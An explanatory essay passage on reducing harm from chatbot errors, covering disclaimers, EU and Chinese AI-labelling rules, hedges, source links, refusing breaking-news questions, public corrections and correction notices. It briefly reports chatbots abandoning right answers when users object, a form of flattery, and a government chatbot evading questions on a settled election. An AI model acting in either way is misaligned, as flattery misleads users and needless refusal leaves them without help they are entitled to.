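The cheapest measure is a standing disclaimer like ChatGPT's, which is meant to make people check important answers. It takes up little of the user's attention, but users can't tell from it which answers to check, and Spearing and colleagues found no detectable benefit. A disclaimer might do more if it stated how often the chatbot had been right on the kind of question asked, such as questions about news less than a day old. Disclaimers may be so vague because developers would have to measure and publish such figures.

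The law increasingly requires AI labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act obliges developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on AI-made text, images, audio and video. Organisations must disclose when they use AI to make deepfakes or to write text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but EU institutions later moved to give systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks.

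China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a visible or audible label on much of what they generate, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark posts as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made, depending on the evidence they find.

Both sets of rules concern where content came from. An accurate AI summary of an election result gets the same label as an invented one, and a false article written by a person gets none. The European exception for reviewed text is sensible if the reviewer checks the facts, but a careless editor can remove the need for a label without correcting any errors. The rules may well help people recognise fake recordings. As a warning about accuracy, though, a label has the same defect as a disclaimer. In most of the experiments that tested both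 true and false items, labels did not help people tell them apart.

### Hedges, links and declining to answer

Hedges on particular claims should lead people to check the answers that need it. Yona and colleagues suggest keeping hedges local, for example by flagging one date in a long answer or one line of code. Most of the text then has no hedges, which partly answers the commercial objection that users prefer decisive replies. The main drawback is that people reject some right answers. Researchers have tested hedging more thoroughly than any other measure in this section. Well-placed hedges helped, but hedges based on a model's own uncertainty were much less successful.

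Links to sources can help readers catch errors even when the model doesn't know it is wrong. They should let a reader see whether a claim rests on a named photographer or an anonymous post. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when a chatbot supplied sources, whereas explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. However, links take time to produce and read, and few people seem to open them. A link to a real page that doesn't support the claim may even make an error more convincing if the reader doesn't open it. Developers could reduce this risk by quoting the supporting sentence beside the link, so readers can check the claim without leaving the answer.

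Declining to answer questions about breaking news is meant to prevent errors when they are most common. This has an advantage over declining whenever the model is unsure, because a system can recognise a recent event by its date. When false reports fill the search results, a chatbot may be confident in a wrong answer, and a rule based on its uncertainty would not stop the error.

Nobody seems to have tested such a rule in an experiment. The closest evidence is NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated false claims more often after companies made them decline fewer questions, but the same updates also changed how the chatbots searched. A bare refusal would leave people without help when they most want it, and might send them to a worse source. The chatbot would probably do better to report what reliable outlets have established, when they reported it, and what nobody has yet confirmed.

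A rule like this needs to depend on how much evidence exists, not on how controversial the question is. America.gov's chatbot declined to discuss the 2020 election almost six years afterward, when the evidence was overwhelming. An answer like that protects the operator from embarrassment and leaves the user less informed. Anthropic's rules would probably count it as evasion, although they let businesses that build on Claude restrict the topics Claude discusses.

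### Correcting an answer people have already seen

A chatbot that makes an error in a public thread can correct itself in the same thread. The correction should reach at least some of the people who saw the mistake, and it gives anyone who finds the thread through a search the right answer along with the wrong one. Sen and Lee's participants trusted a chatbot more when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it, but they were chatting in private. In a public argument, the side that quoted the wrong answer may think the company gave in to pressure.

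That suspicion will sometimes be justified. Chatbots can also abandon a right answer because a user objects to it, which is a form of the flattery that OpenAI's rules forbid. A chatbot that corrects itself should therefore state what new evidence prompted the correction. The correction may also contain a new mistake, as Grok's did when it withdrew the false Mamdani quotation.

The placement of a correction matters too, because people who see only the first reply will miss a correction posted twenty replies later. Deleting the first reply protects new readers, but it leaves those who already believed it with no explanation. The best arrangement is probably to keep the original visible, cross it out, and put the correction directly above it, though screenshots taken before the correction will still show the error unmarked.

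Notices to individual users could reach people who never return to the conversation that contained the error. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post if a Community Note later appears on it, and in 2020 Facebook began showing messages to people who had interacted with harmful false claims about COVID-19. A chatbot company that stores conversations could similarly search them for a known error and show a correction the next time each affected user logs in. No developer is known to have tested this for factual errors.

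The difficulty is finding the right conversations. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations contain the error, and a search program finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the others. The developer would then send 900 useful notices and 4,995 mistaken ones, so about 85% of the people notified would never have received the wrong answer. They would first hear the false claim in its correction, and might start ignoring the notices. A second, stricter check of the 5,895 flagged conversations would remove most of these mistakes at little extra cost.

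Privacy is a harder problem, because some users won't want a company searching old conversations about their health or politics, even to help them. Users could agree to it in advance, but those who agree may be people who already check answers. The company also can't reach people who deleted the conversation or who run a copy of the model on their own computer. Each notice is also written evidence of a mistake, so a company's lawyers may object. It would therefore make sense to start with a few serious errors, such as a wrong drug dose or polling date, and to measure whether the people notified change their minds.

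### Should a chatbot discourage people from relying on it?

The case for discouraging deference is that a popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to millions of people. If a thousand people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will almost certainly be right. If they all follow a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person is right more often, but one time in ten they are all wrong and none of them notices. This is one way to understand Askell and colleagues' concern about a model that makes people's views more alike.

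The opposing case is that most of the answers people would reject are right. Take a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time without it. If a warning makes the user reject a fifth of its answers at random and rely on their own judgement for those, their accuracy falls from 90% to

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

On breaking news, where the chatbot might be right only 45% of the time, the same warning would raise the user's accuracy from 45% to 48%. General advice to be sceptical therefore lowers users' accuracy on subjects where a chatbot is usually right, which are probably most of what people ask about.

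The example of the thousand people also assumes that they would think independently without the chatbot. Many of them would have seen the same rumour on the same platform, and a chatbot that is usually right could break their agreement on something false. It seems more useful for developers to help people adjust their trust, for example by publishing accuracy by topic and providing evidence they can check, than to urge them to trust the chatbot less on every topic.
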